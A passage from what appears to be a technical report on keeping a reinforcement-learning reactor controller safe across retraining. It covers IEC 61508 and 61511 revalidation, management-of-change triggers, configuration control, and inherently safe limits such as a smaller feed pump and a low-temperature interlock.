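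The engineers have to redo the loss scenarios because their causes lie in the reward, the simulator and the data, and retraining changes at least one of these. A fix can also introduce a new cause. If the engineers retrain on two years of plant records, nearly all of the batches will be ordinary. TR 5469 warns that reinforcing a model with common cases can steer it away from rare but real ones. The new policy might handle the fouled jacket well but a cold tank worse than before.

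According to IEC's summary, the software part of the new IEC 61508 adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not damaged something that used to work. With conventional software, engineers can work out which functions a change could affect and repeat only the tests for those. Adelard thinks this is not possible for AI, because a change to the training can alter the response to any input. Even reordering the same training data can produce a noticeably different model. Any such change is therefore likely to require complete revalidation. Running the old and new policies on the same simulated batches would still be useful, since the batches where they differ most are good ones for a chemist to examine.

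Operating experience is the hardest evidence to replace, because it was gathered under the old policy. A plant that retrained every year would never have more than one year of experience with any version, and a year without a demand is not enough to support a claimed rate below about 3 a year. Engineers might reasonably give some credit for experience with similar earlier versions, but they would find a particular amount hard to defend when nobody can predict how retraining changed the policy.

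### What should trigger a review

IEC 61511 calls for a plant to analyse and authorise any modification of the safety instrumented system (SIS) before making it, and to repeat the affected safety work. A learned policy that runs alongside the interlock is outside the SIS, so retraining it would not necessarily start that process. The plant's general management-of-change procedure has to cover retraining.

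Such procedures commonly exempt replacements in kind, such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. A retrained policy is a different controller, but it could easily pass as a replacement in kind because the new file has the same name, size, inputs and outputs as the old one and runs on the same computer. The procedure should therefore state explicitly that the exemption does not cover retrained policies.

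Adelard adds that changes elsewhere in the plant can make the existing training and test data unsuitable even if nobody touches the policy. For the reactor, a review should follow any of these:

- a change to the policy's weights, reward, simulator, training data, inputs or decision interval
- a new catalyst supplier, stirrer, control valve or cooling arrangement
- the replacement or recalibration of a sensor the policy uses
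- a change to the interlock's limit or response time, or to the monitor
- a new temperature target or batch size
- more demands in a year than the analysis assumed, or a rising peak in S from batch to batch

Some reviews don't require retraining. After a sensor replacement, for example, an engineer might only have to confirm that the new sensor's error and delay are within the range already tested.

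The reactor's engineers also need to know exactly which version of the policy the plant approved. Adelard recommends configuration control over everything that shaped the model, including the data, the algorithm and the training process. The engineers should be able to reproduce the approved policy from their records and return to it if the new one performs badly.

### Does revalidation cancel the benefit of learning?

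The main attraction of a learned controller is that it can improve as the plant changes. If every improvement requires a new set of loss scenarios, tests and demand estimates, operators may decide retraining is not worth the trouble and keep running an outdated policy. Adelard partly accepts this. It expects that some AI systems will be practical only where few updates are likely, and advises operators to consider the cost of maintaining the justification while the system is still in development.

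Computing is the smaller part of that work. At ten minutes per batch, 2,995 simulated batches take about five hours on 100 processors, and the 9,000 needed to support a figure of 0.1 demands a year take about 15 hours. People must then compare the simulator with the plant as it is now, look for new causes, examine the failures and approve the result. A team could manage this once a year, perhaps during a maintenance shutdown, but hardly every week. It would be impossible for a policy that updated itself during each batch, which is why Adelard would confine continuous learning to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the system might learn to do.

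A plant can reduce the work by enforcing limits outside the policy. TR 5469 repeats the order of preference in IEC 61508, which puts inherently safe design ahead of protective devices. The smaller feed pump is an example of inherently safe design. If no command from the policy can overfill the tank, the team doesn't have to show after each retraining that the policy still avoids overfilling it.

The pump alone does not fully protect the reactor, because the policy could still overcool the tank and slow the reaction. To cover this case, the engineers could add a conventional interlock that blocks the feed below 85 °C. By the rough rule that a reaction slows by half for every 10 °C of cooling, its rate at 85 °C is about 71% of its rate at 90 °C. The cooler tank can safely hold slightly more reactant, an X of 0.30 compared with 0.27. With both effects included, the pump's maximum rate must be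 about 20% lower than if the tank always stayed at 90 °C.

With both limits in place, UCA-2, starting the feed too early (UCA-4) and overcooling while the feed continues (UCA-8) would no longer depend on the policy. Too little cooling (UCA-7) could still create demands on the interlock, so the team would have to estimate the demand rate again, unless the owners had bought an interlock reliable enough for a demand in every batch. The team would also have to check that the new policy still made a good product.

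Besides making batches longer, the limits mean that retraining can only improve the policy within the range the pump allows, which may exclude the fast feeding that made learning attractive. Even without retraining, the pump would be too large if the catalyst were less active than the engineers had allowed for.
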